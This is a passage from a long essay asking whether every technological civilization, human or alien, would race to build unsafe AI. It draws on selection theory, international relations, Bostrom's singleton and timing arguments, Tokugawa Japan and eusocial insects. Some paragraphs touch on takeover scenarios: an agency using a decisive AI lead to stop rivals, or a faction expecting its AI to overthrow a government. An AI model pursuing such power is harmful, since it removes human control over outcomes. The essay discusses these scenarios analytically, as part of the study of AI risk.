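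Even that may be too much to conclude, because people in a race are more likely to ask whether races are universal. If only racing civilizations asked the question, everyone who asked it would be in a race, however rare races were, so being in one would be no evidence of how common they are. If non-racing civilizations asked it half as often as racing ones, our own race would favour the hypothesis that all civilizations race over the hypothesis that half do by only three to two.

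More evidence from Earth would not solve this problem. The missile race, the ozone treaty and the choices of 340 volunteers help explain when humans race, but they all concern one species with one history.

The human AI race is also unfinished. It shows that a civilization can enter such a race, but not how often these races end in disaster. A civilization might race for years and then agree to stop. The AI companies now say they would like to do this, but it is not yet clear whether humans can.

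## Would intelligent species elsewhere be divided into rivals?

An AI race requires several independent parties that can build powerful AI, which is the second of the five premises. We can't tell from the human example whether other species meet this condition, so people who expect them to be divided into rivals rely on theory, mostly natural selection, because it doesn't depend on the details of life on Earth.

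### Selection on any planet

Natural selection occurs wherever individuals differ, offspring resemble their parents, and some of those differences affect how many offspring an individual leaves. Traits that lead to more offspring then become more common. This process doesn't require DNA, carbon or a planet like ours, and Darwin worked it out without modern genetics.

Natural selection is also the only process we know of that can produce the appearance of design without a designer. So anything with limbs, senses or a metabolism, including every species that could build AI, must have evolved by natural selection or been built by something that did.

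The next step in the argument is less certain. Resources are limited, so selection often favours whatever gets more of them than its neighbours. Kristian Rönn, in a summary of the book *The Darwinian Trap*, uses "Darwinian demon" to mean a selection pressure that drives agents to harm others for their own gain. He thinks such pressures act on companies and countries as well as organisms, and that global arms races are their latest product.

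Companies and countries meet the conditions for natural selection only loosely. They differ and copy one another's methods, but there are only about 200 countries, and they don't have offspring. Selection also needs many rounds to shape anything complicated, and an AI race might last only a few years. If AI laboratories compete ruthlessly, that is probably due less to selection among them than to incentives to move fast and to the ambitions and fears, evolved long ago, of the people who run them.

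A bigger gap in the argument is that selection among individuals can explain why members of a species compete, but it doesn't determine how many political groups they form or how many of those groups can build AI. Individuals can compete within a single political group, as office workers in the same country do for promotion.

### The fastest settlers

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) uses selection to predict how settlers would behave as they spread from star to star. He assumes that settlers' values differ or can change, that each colony is free to act on its own values, that nobody can enforce ownership of an unsettled star, and that the expansion lasts a long time.

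If colonies at the leading edge of the expansion could still increase in number while keeping their place there, some could give up part of that increase to leave sooner or fly further. Their descendants would pull ahead and become the new leading edge. This can continue until the settlers in front are moving at the highest speed they can sustain, at which point an average of only one of the ships a colony launches survives to found another colony. Most of the original settlers may have preferred a quiet life, but that preference doesn't affect the frontier because the people who held it are no longer there.

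This is a stronger argument than the claim that evolved creatures are selfish, because a few unusual settlers are enough to produce the result. But it can't establish that a species will be divided, because it assumes diverse, independent colonies with no authority over them. Hanson says that other assumptions are also reasonable, and leaves property rights and other forms of coordination among colonies to later research. Hanson (2008) says that whether our descendants use up their surroundings or preserve them depends on how strongly they coordinate during "a crucial era". He notes that coordination in biology is only local. Genes coordinate within a body and creatures within a tribe, but tribes compete.

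*Space races*, a later analysis of how fast a species could settle the universe, raises another difficulty. Hanson's settlers make short trips, so selection has many generations to act on. If ships travelled much farther, selection would have few generations to act on and so less influence. An AI race also involves few generations, but if the developers already differ in how careful they are, a single round may be enough to put the least careful one in front.

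Hanson also quotes the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman, who applied selection to whole civilizations and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They argued in 1983 that violent civilizations don't last long after inventing apocalyptic weapons, so the ones that survive must be peaceful, down to "every state and every individual". If the weapons came well before AI, violent civilizations might destroy themselves before any AI race could start. On Earth, nuclear weapons arrived about eighty years before the present AI race, and humans have survived those years without becoming nearly as peaceful as the survivors Sagan and Newman describe.

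### How selection produces cooperation

Natural selection produces cooperation as well as competition. Vallstrom (2026), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, imagines four equally skilled foragers, two who share with each other and two who don't. One day, one forager in each pair finds more food than it can use and the other finds nothing. The lucky sharer feeds its partner, while the unlucky non-sharer starves. When the lucky foragers later have a bad spell, the sharer's partner feeds it in return, but the remaining non-sharer has nobody to help it and starves too.

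Long spells of bad luck are normal for some hunters. Vallstrom cites a finding that Hadza hunters of large game averaged one success per 37 days of hunting during the wet season. If each day's luck is independent, such a hunter has a 76% chance of catching nothing in ten days. If ten of them pool their catch, the chance that the whole group gets nothing in that time is about 6%.

Biologists know several ways for cooperation to spread. An animal that helps its relatives also helps spread the genes it shares with them. Reciprocity works between individuals likely to meet again, and reputation extends it to strangers, because those known to help others are more likely to receive help. Punishment makes cheating less advantageous. All of these could operate on any planet where organisms compete.

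Kinship, reputation, reciprocity and punishment would not work equally well as means of sustaining cooperation among the builders of powerful AI. Rival states are not close relatives, so kinship would not lead them to cooperate. Reputation requires each side to see what the other has done, which is difficult when most research happens out of sight. Reciprocity and punishment both require a later round, and there might not be one if one side gains a decisive lead in AI.

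#### Rivals that merged

Cooperation has gone furthest where former competitors became parts of a single organism. Genes that had copied themselves separately joined to form genomes. One microbe engulfed another, and their descendants became the first complex cells. Later, cells formed bodies. Biologists call these events major evolutionary transitions. A complex organism needs many parts that serve a common purpose, so complex life elsewhere has probably gone through similar mergers.

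Such mergers are rare because the parts must have almost identical interests. The cells in a human body all descend from one fertilized egg, so a cell in the hand can pass on its genes by helping the sperm or egg cells. Slime moulds can form groups from cells that are not all clones. Cheats can spread in these groups, and the groups' division of labour has remained limited.

Each merger reduced conflict among the parts but also created a larger competitor. Cells mostly stopped fighting one another when they formed animals, but the animals fought. Rönn describes the history of life as a series of such struggles. Short strands of RNA, a relative of DNA, copied themselves faster than long ones and threatened to crowd out any that carried useful information, until membranes sheltered the long strands. Immune defences held back cancer, and language made laws possible, which let tribes form larger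 societies. The last row of his table pairs today's nations with their arms races and has only a question mark in the column for the cooperative solution.

Rönn warns that we may be seeing only the successes, so the series may be a poor guide to whether nations will merge next. In a simplified version of his example, there are 10 billion sealed rooms full of life, and in each generation every room has a one in six chance of producing a mutation that destroys everything in it. After 126 generations, about one room still has inhabitants, who might conclude from their long history that life is safe. Rönn acknowledges the strong objection that real ecosystems may be too diverse for any one mutation to kill everything, and that they tend to stabilize after a catastrophe.

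The warning bears more on how many species reach the point of building AI than on what those species are like. Every species that gets that far has come from one of the lucky rooms and has a long series of successful mergers behind it, but it may still fail at the next merger.

### Do societies become more cooperative with age?

Vallstrom argues that the pressure to cooperate grows as a society becomes richer and safer. The benefit people get from material resources often rises only with the logarithm of the amount they have. Suppose someone with 100 units gives one to someone with only one. On a natural logarithmic scale, the giver loses 0.01 of benefit and the receiver gains 0.69. The rich therefore lose very little by giving, and even a small chance of a favour in return can make it worthwhile.

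Vallstrom defines diminishing returns strictly, as returns that eventually grow more slowly than the square root, the cube root or any other root of the resources used. Logarithms, even squared or cubed, meet this definition. No feasible amount of extra effort can make such returns significant again, so a society that already has plenty gains almost nothing by taking more.

The evidence comes from human history. World income per person has risen about 1,400% since the start of the industrial revolution. Vallstrom reports that over the past few centuries people have become less violent, sexist and racist, that young American adults became more cooperative over 61 years, and that wealthy people returned misdelivered money more often than poor people. Societies older than ours should have gone further in the same direction. Vallstrom therefore doubts that nuclear war or pollution destroys many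 civilizations, because these are "problems of cooperation" and evolution favours those who solve them. An AI race would seem to be another such problem.

Some of the findings Vallstrom cites are less encouraging. In dictator games, where one player alone decides how to split a sum of money, people give away a smaller share as the sum grows. In some experiments, people are also more willing to lie when they have more to gain. In ultimatum games, where the other player can reject the split and leave both with nothing, people reject fewer unfair offers when the stakes are high. Vallstrom counts accepting such offers as cooperation, but also notes that rejecting low offers encourages fairness, so high stakes may protect greedy players. The prize in an AI race could be far larger than any sum in these experiments.

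The fall in violence is also less relevant than it looks. Murder rates reflect how people treat their neighbours, but an AI race is more like how states treat each other. Vallstrom mentions a study that could not establish statistically that war deaths had declined relative to population.

Not every prize has diminishing returns, either. A second house adds less to its owner's comfort than the first. But a state that wants to be safe from a rival needs more power than the rival, however much the state already has, so two very rich states could fear each other as much as two poor ones.

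A species may also fail to solve a problem that cooperation would solve. When the bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* is starving, it forms colonies that share resources. Rönn describes how free riders evolve in these colonies, consume without contributing, and eventually drive the colony to extinction, even though cooperation would have saved every member.

Even if Vallstrom is right about old societies, a society must survive long enough to become old. Complex biological adaptations take thousands of years in a species like ours. Culture changes faster, but some of that change must wait for a new generation because adults seldom change their basic values. A species that would eventually become peaceful might therefore develop AI before then.

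### When the average improves and the danger grows

A rise in average cooperation may not help if one reckless developer is enough to cause a disaster. Suppose that 20 states can build powerful AI and each independently has a 10% chance of being reckless. The chance that at least one is reckless is 88%. If each state's chance falls to 2%, the overall chance falls to 33%. But if AI has meanwhile become cheap enough for 200 states to build, the overall chance is 98%.

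These figures assume that each state's character is independent of the others' and that careful states can't stop a reckless one. Either assumption could be wrong, but the figures still show why Sagan and Newman needed every state and individual to be peaceful, not just most of them.

Cooperation can also make competitors stronger. Building powerful AI, at least as humans do it, takes thousands of people who trust one another enough to share their work, and many more who supply them with chips, electricity and money. A species that couldn't cooperate on this scale might never build such AI, while one whose members trusted everyone equally might have no rival builders. A race is most likely between these extremes, when individuals trust others in their company or nation but not outsiders. Competition between groups can produce this pattern, because a group whose members help each other may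 defeat one whose members don't.

### Rivalry as something states learn

Neorealist political theorists such as Kenneth Waltz also argue that rivalry is inevitable, because states have no ruler above them, a condition known as anarchy, and so must look after themselves. Their argument would apply to states of any species. Wendt (1992), in *Anarchy is what States Make of it*, accepts that states do behave this way but denies that anarchy forces them to.

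He points out that British missiles do not mean the same thing to the United States as Soviet ones did. The weapons might be equally destructive, but Americans regarded one country as a friend and the other as an enemy. Wendt describes three kinds of relationship that states can have without a ruler:

- **Competitive:** each state sees another's gain as its own loss.
- **Individualistic:** each state looks after its own security and is indifferent to that of others.
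- **Cooperative:** each state treats the security of the others as partly its own responsibility.

States arrive at one of these by dealing with each other. One makes a gesture, the other interprets it and responds, and after enough exchanges both have settled expectations. Wendt illustrates the start of this process with aliens visiting Earth. If they arrived in a thousand ships and destroyed New York, we would treat them as enemies. If they came in one ship with what seemed to be a message of peace, we would be alert but would probably try to reassure them. We would not have been in an arms race with them beforehand in either case.

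One objection is that a single aggressor can force everyone else to arm. Wendt agrees that "one predator will best a hundred pacifists", but argues that the damage depends on when the predator appears. If states already distrust each other, they will struggle to form an alliance against it, and any alliance may collapse once the predator is gone. If they already treat an attack on one as an attack on all, they will fight the predator together and win unless it is stronger than all of them combined. A decisive lead in AI might give it that strength, so a community of peaceful states would have to act before the predator's AI was ready.

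Wendt also explains why rivalry is hard to unlearn. Once states compete, those that behave generously tend to suffer for it. Leaders have also made commitments to supporters and allies, and may find it hard to abandon a familiar enemy. Rivalry that began by accident could therefore last until a species was able to build AI.

This argument weakens the case for hostility more than it weakens the second premise, which requires only several independent builders. They need not be enemies, because in the model of Armstrong and colleagues even teams that hardly mind who wins may cut corners on safety. Friendship between alien states would probably make their AI safer, but they would still be separate states that could each build it.

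### Which comes first, union or AI?

None of these arguments settles whether a species will still be divided when it becomes able to build powerful AI. A species that united a century before then might avoid the race, but if it united a century afterward, it would have had to survive the race first.

In *Why a World State is Inevitable* (2003), Wendt went further than he had in 1992. He argued that the struggle of individuals and groups for recognition, combined with the pressures of anarchy, will eventually produce a world state, and guessed that this would take 100 to 200 years. Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, replied that people's freedom to choose makes a world state possible but not inevitable. The disagreement makes little difference to the present race, because a world state formed in 2150 would come too late to prevent a race already under way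 in 2026.

A simple calculation shows what matters. Let *U* be the average number of years a species must wait for political union and *T* the average number it must wait for powerful AI, and suppose that each is equally likely to arrive in any year. The chance that union comes first is

*T*/(*T* + *U*).

If *U* is 150, the chance is 25% when *T* is 50 and 77% when *T* is 500. The chance depends only on the ratio of the two waits, so slower invention helps only if politics slows down less. A species that did everything ten times more slowly would have the same chance.

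Some of the inventions that bring AI closer could also bring political union closer. Ships and radios help a government rule a large territory, and terrible weapons may give states a reason to unite. But unions can break up, and one that collapsed just before AI arrived would not prevent a race to build it.

In *The Convergent Path to the Stars*, Riché expects a single intelligent species to dominate each planet and prevent others from arising, so any rivals would have to come from within that species. He also describes contests among regions and countries. If these left only one winner, it would have no other country to race against when AI arrived. But Riché allows that some of these contests may eliminate as few as a quarter of the competitors. A race among countries therefore depends on the earlier contests leaving several survivors.

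### Three imagined worlds

Geography may influence how many rival states survive. *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues, 2023) models how states form across Europe and Asia, using detailed maps of terrain and farmland. In the model, terrain alone was enough to explain why Europe had many states while China became unified. The location of productive land, especially a large fertile region in northern China, could also be enough to produce this result.

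Three hypothetical worlds, called Ridge, Plain and Elder, differ in geography, lifespan and speed of invention. On each of them, independent states need ten generations (an invented figure) of peaceful dealings before they trust one another enough to unite by agreement.

| | Ridge | Plain | Elder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fertile land | Many valleys divided by mountains | One great plain | Many valleys divided by mountains |
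| Length of a generation | 25 years | 25 years | 1,000 years |
| Time needed for union by agreement | 250 years | 250 years | 10,000 years |
| Time from first steam engine to powerful AI | 150 years | 1,500 years | 1,500 years |

On Ridge, the mountains keep any one state from conquering the rest. If the states began dealing peacefully with each other only with the steam engine, they would be able to build AI a century before they could have learned to trust each other, so Ridge would still be divided. Division would not guarantee a race, though. If one valley industrialized long before the others, it might be the only one able to build AI.

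On Plain, whoever controls the fertile land can support the largest army and absorb its neighbours. Conquest doesn't require trust, so union could come thousands of years before the steam engine. But it might not last, since China has been unified and divided several times. If Plain were united for 80% of its history, there would be a one in five chance that it was divided when AI arrived. A united Plain could also allow several companies to build AI, as the United States does, and those companies might race each other.

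Elder has the same speed of invention as Plain but Ridge's geography, and its inhabitants live for thousands of years. Such patient people could still end up in a race, because if union has to wait for ten new generations, AI arrives 8,500 years before it. Even if invention also slowed to match the length of a generation, and took six generations as it does on Ridge, AI would arrive after 6,000 years, still before union.

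Long lives might help Elder in another way. Its rulers could expect to deal with one another for thousands of years, which would give them a strong reason to keep their promises. Separate states might then restrain themselves without ever uniting. But the rulers would also remember every betrayal. On Earth, everyone who started a war is dead within a century or so, and their successors can make peace without forgiving them. On Elder, the people who fought over the valleys before the steam engine could still be in charge when their engineers learned to build AI.

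## Could a civilization under one authority avoid the race?

Of the three imagined worlds, Plain is the most likely to have one government when its engineers learn to build AI. That government would have no rival state to fear. This seems to make Plain an exception to the claim that every technological civilization races, though "united" can mean several things, and some kinds of unity would not prevent the race.

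A civilization might avoid the race if it were a singleton, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". A singleton can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it controls major features of its territory, such as taxation. It could be a world democracy, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. Its inhabitants could still pursue very different goals and elect their leaders.

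A dominant state is not a singleton. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons, yet it could not stop the Soviet Union from building them.

Most treaty systems also fall short of being singletons, because a country can refuse to join or can pull out. But Bostrom thinks a singleton could exist without any government. Suppose a moral code tells its followers to favour others who follow it. If enough people follow it and can spot violations, even selfish people gain by joining, and the code may spread to everyone. If it also coordinated the behaviour of the whole world, it would count as a singleton. Nobody could profit by abandoning it, as a country might by leaving an ordinary treaty.

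A shared culture counts as a single authority only if it gives everyone fundamentally the same goals. The kings of medieval Europe shared a church but fought each other for centuries. Even people with identical values can have conflicting goals, as when two rulers each care only about their own glory.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies and grey ones are mixed blessings. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humans have not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck. He hypothesizes that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as anything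 at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people.

The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

- **Weak preventive policing.** States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
- **Weak global governance.** The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when states think their security is at stake.
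- **Varied motives.** Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

A race between states depends mainly on weak global governance. Bostrom considers technologies that give states a strong incentive to do something destructive, even though all would be better off if none did it, and he lists AI among the possible sources of such a technology. He says an effective world authority could trivially solve the problem by forbidding the destructive action.

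Policing would matter more if small groups could build dangerous AI in secret. Bostrom imagines a society in which everyone wears a collar fitted with cameras and microphones, and AI alerts human officers to anything suspicious. At $140 per person per year, this would cost less than 1% of the world's economic output. The bloodiest wars have been between states that were very good at controlling their own people, and Bostrom doubts that surveillance within each country would do much about arms races between countries. He thinks it could make those races worse.

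The argument for a race assumes several independent builders with no binding agreement to slow down. A singleton could change the first condition by keeping AI development to itself, or the second by letting many companies build AI and enforcing a speed limit. Under a world government too weak to do either, companies might still race to profit first, though winning would no longer bring victory over a foreign enemy.

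The other two premises would still hold. AI could still become powerful before anyone knew how to make it safe, and haste would still reduce safety. A singleton would therefore have one less reason to hurry, but hurrying would still be dangerous. The same caveat applies to Soares's remark that a hive mind would not need to rush.

One of Bostrom's examples shows how much removing competition might matter. In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, and calculations showed that it would not. Bostrom asks what would have happened if the calculations had shown a 1% chance that it would, and if settling the matter would have taken another ten years. The Manhattan Project's leaders would have wanted to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would not wait. A world government could have waited the ten years because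 it would have had no rival to fear.

### In a hurry without a rival

A lone developer may still be impatient. Even the monopolist in *Racing to Ruin* accepted a 44% chance of disaster for the sake of future earnings, and a government might have a stronger motive than money. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares launching superintelligent AI to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, since everyone now alive will die without it. He assumes that people can expect to live another 40 years without such AI. With it, he assumes, medicine could hold their yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If the choice is to launch now or never, and *x* is the chance that launching kills everyone, then launching raises life expectancy when

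(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40.

This is true for any risk below about 97%.

A government could also wait for safer AI. Bostrom models this choice by assuming that the risk falls as research continues, while people go on dying of other causes. In his model, the best delay is usually less than ten years. It is short if safety research is very fast, because the risk soon becomes small, or very slow, because waiting achieves little.

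The table applies this reasoning to three decision-makers who care only about their own lifespans. The risk starts at 50%, and each year of research removes a tenth of the remaining risk.

| Decision-maker | Expected years left without AI | Highest acceptable risk, if now or never | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elderly dictator | 15 | 99% | 2.5 years | 38% |
| Average human | 40 | 97% | 9 years | 19% |
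| Member of a long-lived species | 1,000 | 29% | 50 years | 0.3% |

After nine years, another year of research would reduce the average human's risk by about two percentage points. But that person also has a one in 40 chance of dying during the year and missing the long life that AI might bring, which roughly cancels out the benefit of waiting. The dictator is much more likely to die while waiting, so he launches sooner and accepts twice the risk.

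How long a singleton would wait therefore depends on whose lives it counts. Bostrom considers only people who already exist, but notes his earlier finding that very long delays can be best if future generations also count and the delay makes their existence more secure. A singleton would not necessarily be patient, but a patient one could wait, while a patient state with a reckless rival might feel unable to.

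### Mistakes with nobody to point them out

A singleton may also misjudge the danger. Bostrom distinguishes disasters caused by a failure to coordinate from those that well-coordinated leaders would still cause because they wrongly believed that a technology's benefits outweighed its risks.

Experts made such a mistake in the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. American scientists expected an explosion of about 6 megatons, and no more than 8. They had assumed that only one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb would contribute, but both did, and the explosion reached 15 megatons. Fallout poisoned people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The United States was testing bombs because of the Cold War, but a united world could have made the same error about lithium.

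Rivals can help correct errors. Bostrom points out in his paper on singletons that a state with ruinous policies may lose its people to emigration, fall behind its competitors or learn from a more successful neighbour. A singleton has no rivals, so if it adopted a false theory of how to align AI and silenced its critics, there would be no foreign laboratory to prove it wrong.

This kind of correction comes too late, however, if the first serious mistake kills everyone. In that case, it is better to require several people's approval than to let each of them go ahead alone. Suppose every AI design now available has a fatal flaw, and three review teams each have an independent 20% chance of missing it. If three rival states each launch their own AI once their own team approves, the chance that at least one launches is about 49%. If a single authority launches only when all three teams approve,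 the chance is 0.8%.

It is difficult to keep the teams independent when they have the same employer. If they all trained at the same academy and share its blind spots, three approvals may be no more reliable than one, and the chance rises to 20%. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately preserve a variety of societies within itself, which could keep some of its experts from thinking alike.

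### Rivals inside the state

Parts of a united government can compete with one another. In the 1950s, the US Army and the US Air Force developed separate missiles, Jupiter and Thor, for much the same purpose. The Soviet Union had no private companies, yet its design bureaus competed for the work of sending cosmonauts to the Moon. The ministries of a world government might likewise race to build AI for credit or a larger budget. A minister who reported that the AI was not safe enough might lose the project to one who said it was ready.

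Unlike rival states, ministries have a superior who can merge their projects or dismiss anyone who cuts corners. But an order from above can settle who wins such a contest without ending the duplicated work. In 1956, the US secretary of defense ruled that the Air Force would operate all land-based missiles of that range, but the Army went on developing Jupiter, and both missiles entered service.

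A single authority would be less able to prevent a race between factions that were competing to replace it. A faction that expected its AI to overthrow the government would not fear punishment, because it would expect to control the government soon. The temptation to race might be greatest when a ruler was dying and several heirs had supporters among the engineers.

A government that a faction could overthrow in this way would not be a singleton, because by Bostrom's definition a singleton can prevent internal threats. A singleton would therefore avoid an internal race for supreme power almost by definition. It is uncertain how many civilizations that look united would meet the definition, and even a government that had met it for a thousand years might stop doing so once its subjects could build powerful AI.

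### Rivals that nobody can see

A united civilization might also hurry because it feared civilizations on other worlds. It could not inspect their laboratories or sign a treaty with them, and it might not know whether they existed. If they could reach it, or if it had independent colonies in space, it would not be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, however firmly it governed its own planet.

But hurrying would probably do little good. Suppose one other civilization within reach will build powerful AI, and is equally likely to do so at any time in a 100-million-year period that includes the present. That period is short compared with the galaxy's age of over 10 billion years. If the united civilization delays its own AI by a century, the chance that the other one overtakes it in that time is one in a million. With 1,000 such civilizations, the chance that at least one does is about one in a thousand.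 Assuming that coming second is as bad as being destroyed by one's own AI, the delay is then worthwhile if a century of research reduces the risk of destruction by more than a tenth of a percentage point.

Two civilizations could be in an AI race even if each were perfectly united. This could happen if astronomers on one planet detected radio signals from another 50 light years away. They would know that its inhabitants had reached a similar stage of technology, but any promise to slow down would be 50 years old when it arrived. Distance would offer some protection, since an AI built on one planet could not reach the other for at least 50 years, and the slower side might finish its own in that time.

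A frightened government might not reason this way. It could imagine hostile aliens without evidence, as human governments have sometimes imagined plots, and an ambitious minister could use that fear to win support for a faster programme.

### How the authority came to power

A singleton might result from an AI race. Bostrom thinks that an agency with a decisive lead in AI could use it to stop everyone else from catching up. A civilization united in this way would face no later race, but it would already have raced to build powerful AI. So a singleton is an exception to strict universality only if it forms before powerful AI exists.

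A singleton could also form in other ways. Human societies have grown from bands of hunter-gatherers into chiefdoms, city-states and nations. The League of Nations and the United Nations each followed a world war. On another planet, a war fought with less dangerous weapons might leave a single government long before anyone could build AI. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton.

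Waiting until the danger is obvious may not leave enough time. Bostrom notes that countries can take decades to negotiate an agreement, but they could need protection very soon after recognizing a danger. Trying to unite the world quickly by force is also risky, because states that expect to be conquered have a strong reason to build any weapon that might prevent it.

### The price of escape

Many people would regard a single world authority, or singleton, as a disaster in itself. Bostrom writes that if a singleton turns bad, "a whole civilization goes bad", and better technology for surveillance and mind control might make that permanent.

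The economist Bryan Caplan argued at Econlib (2005) that a totalitarian state's survival depends on whether its next generation of leaders believes in the system. As long as freer countries exist, the state has to expose its future leaders to them or fall dangerously far behind, and what those leaders learn may weaken their faith. Under a world government there would be no freer countries, which is why Caplan considered movement towards one the great political danger. Ilya Somin adds in the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* that people could not escape a bad world government by emigrating, as they can a bad national one.

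Even a very capable world government might not help. Hanson warns in *Beware Competent World Govt* that it might pursue the wrong goal. If it aimed to preserve itself and keep its residents content, it might suppress every rival and keep people comfortable while the population shrank towards extinction.

One answer is to give the authority very few powers. Bostrom says his argument supports only the ability to prevent catastrophes, for example by stopping wars between great powers and regulating the most dangerous technologies. Such an authority could leave almost everything else to elected national governments. But if it alone controlled powerful AI, those governments might be unable to keep it within its limits. Bostrom acknowledges that strong surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and that a world government could become a single point of failure. He says almost nothing about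 how likely these outcomes are and does not judge whether the benefits would outweigh them.

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 while spreading power across more companies and countries, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. The plan would provide some of the delay a singleton could, but without concentrating power. However, it would need many independent parties to accept a limit and keep to it, which is the problem a singleton is supposed to solve.

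Despite these objections, a singleton is still an exception to the claim that every civilization would race to build unsafe AI, because a civilization under a tyranny could avoid the race.

### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

Japan once went from fierce military competition to more than two centuries of peace under one government. Its warlords were fighting a long series of civil wars when Portuguese travellers brought matchlock guns, traditionally in 1543. Japanese smiths were soon making large numbers of them. The Tokugawa family won the decisive battle in 1600 and ruled until 1868 through a military government called the shogunate. After the shogunate crushed a rebellion in 1638, Japan had no serious civil war for over two hundred years.

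Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, made the period famous with his 1979 book *Giving Up the Gun*, in which he claimed that the Japanese had abandoned firearms and gone back to the sword. Kirkus Reviews called this "history's one instance of successfully turning back the clock". Perrin concluded that people can control technology. In *A Giant Step Back* (1979), a reviewer for Dartmouth Alumni Magazine doubted that an oddity from a closed feudal society during a long peace proved this.

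Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, explains that Japanese historians reject Perrin's account because villagers kept their guns, mainly to hunt and to protect their crops from animals. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers had more than 1,000 guns and the warriors had 200. After the rising of 1637–1638, one lord confiscated 324 guns from surviving rebels, but his successor gave them back. People rarely used guns on each other because the authorities settled disputes and severely punished private fighting. Lords and villagers also had an informal understanding that neither would shoot at the other.

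The making and improvement of guns did decline. According to *Tools and regalia* (Galindo García, 2026), the gunsmiths of Sakai made 3,883 guns in 1653 but only about 500 a year, and perhaps far fewer, by the end of the century. At Nagahama, another centre, the shogunate controlled every sale and paid the gunsmiths whether or not they made guns, so that they would not need to sell to its enemies. The Japanese knew about the more advanced flintlock from 1643 but never adopted it widely.

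This partly supports the idea that unity can end a race. Once the warlords stopped fighting, they had little use for better guns, and the shogunate could limit what they bought. But the high output of 1653 came half a century after the decisive battle, when farmers and hunters were still buying guns. Unity had removed the military reason to make guns but not the civilian one. AI has many more civilian uses than a matchlock, so a united civilization might develop it quickly even without an enemy.

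The shogunate was not a singleton, because it could not control foreign powers and because more than 200 lords kept armies of their own. To weaken the lords, it made them spend long periods in the capital and leave their families there as hostages. These measures worked until outsiders arrived. After Britain defeated China in the First Opium War, some Japanese began to study Western gunnery, and in 1853 American warships came to demand that Japan open its ports. *Guns for the Samurai* (Romanchev, 2024) describes how Japan then joined a worldwide wave of rearmament. According to lecture notes by the historian Toru Hoya, the shogunate planned in 1855 to make 10,000 guns and had 8,000 of them by 1861.

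Japan's restraint left it weak when foreigners came, but that does little to justify a united civilization's fear of unseen rivals. The foreigners were only a few decades or centuries ahead because they lived on the same planet, where inventions had long spread between continents. Civilizations around different stars would have no such reason to develop at nearly the same time.

The foreign threat also revived the rivalry between the shogunate and the lords. The shogunate needed the lords to rearm against foreigners, but rearming made each lord more dangerous to the shogunate. *The Global Weapons Trade and the Meiji Restoration* (Hellyer and Fuess, 2020) reports that as the two sides prepared to fight each other, demand for foreign weapons outgrew every other kind of international trade, and Western merchants supplied several sides at once.

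Hoya's notes also describe a contest between old and new guns that the Satsuma domain held in 1865. A master of the matchlock and his best pupils fired repeatedly at a metal target 200 yards away. They usually missed, and their few hits left only faint marks. An 11-year-old boy with an American rifle then put every bullet halfway through the target. Satsuma bought about 6,600 foreign guns through Nagasaki in 1867 and 1868, and its army helped to overthrow the shogunate.

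## Eusocial species and hive minds

The shogunate held the lords' families hostage because it could not count on the lords' loyalty. Some animal societies hold together without such measures. Ants, termites, honeybees and naked mole-rats are eusocial, meaning that several generations live together and share the care of the young, and a few members breed while many help. An intelligent species that lived this way might be unlikely to race, and Soares thinks a hive mind would not need to hurry. However, people use words like "hive" for four different things, some of which would still have rivals.

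- **A eusocial colony** is a single group of breeders and helpers, such as the bees in one hive.
- **A species of many colonies** is the usual arrangement. Honeybees live in millions of separate hives.
- **A species of clones** consists of individuals with almost the same genes, each with a mind of its own.
- **A single mind in many bodies** would share its thoughts among them, much as the two halves of a human brain do. Nobody has found one. A honeybee swarm can choose a new home by pooling what its scouts have seen, but an election also pools many opinions without turning the voters into one mind.

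### Why workers work

Charles Darwin feared at first that sterile workers might be fatal to his theory, since they have no offspring to inherit their traits. In 1964, the biologist William Hamilton showed how natural selection could produce them. Relatives share genes, and according to Hamilton's rule, a gene that makes an animal help a relative spreads when

*rb* > *c*.

Here *c* is the number of offspring the helper gives up, and *b* is the number of extra offspring the relative has because of the help. Their relatedness, *r*, measures how much more likely they are to share a gene than two random members of the population. It is 1 for clones, 1/2 for full siblings in a species like ours, 1/4 for half-siblings and 0 for strangers.

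Suppose an animal that helps another has two fewer offspring as a result. Selection then favours helping a clone who gains more than two offspring, a full sibling who gains more than four, or a half-sibling who gains more than eight. It favours helping a stranger only if the stranger is likely to help in return.

Relatedness depends on how a colony begins. If one queen who has mated once founds it, all her offspring are full siblings, however many there are. Biologists call this kind of founding a reproductive bottleneck. In ants, bees and wasps, a male has only one set of genes and passes all of it to every daughter, which raises the relatedness of full sisters to 3/4. If only the queen breeds, a worker's genes can reach the next generation only through the queen's offspring, so a worker who harms the colony also makes her own genes less likely to be passed on.

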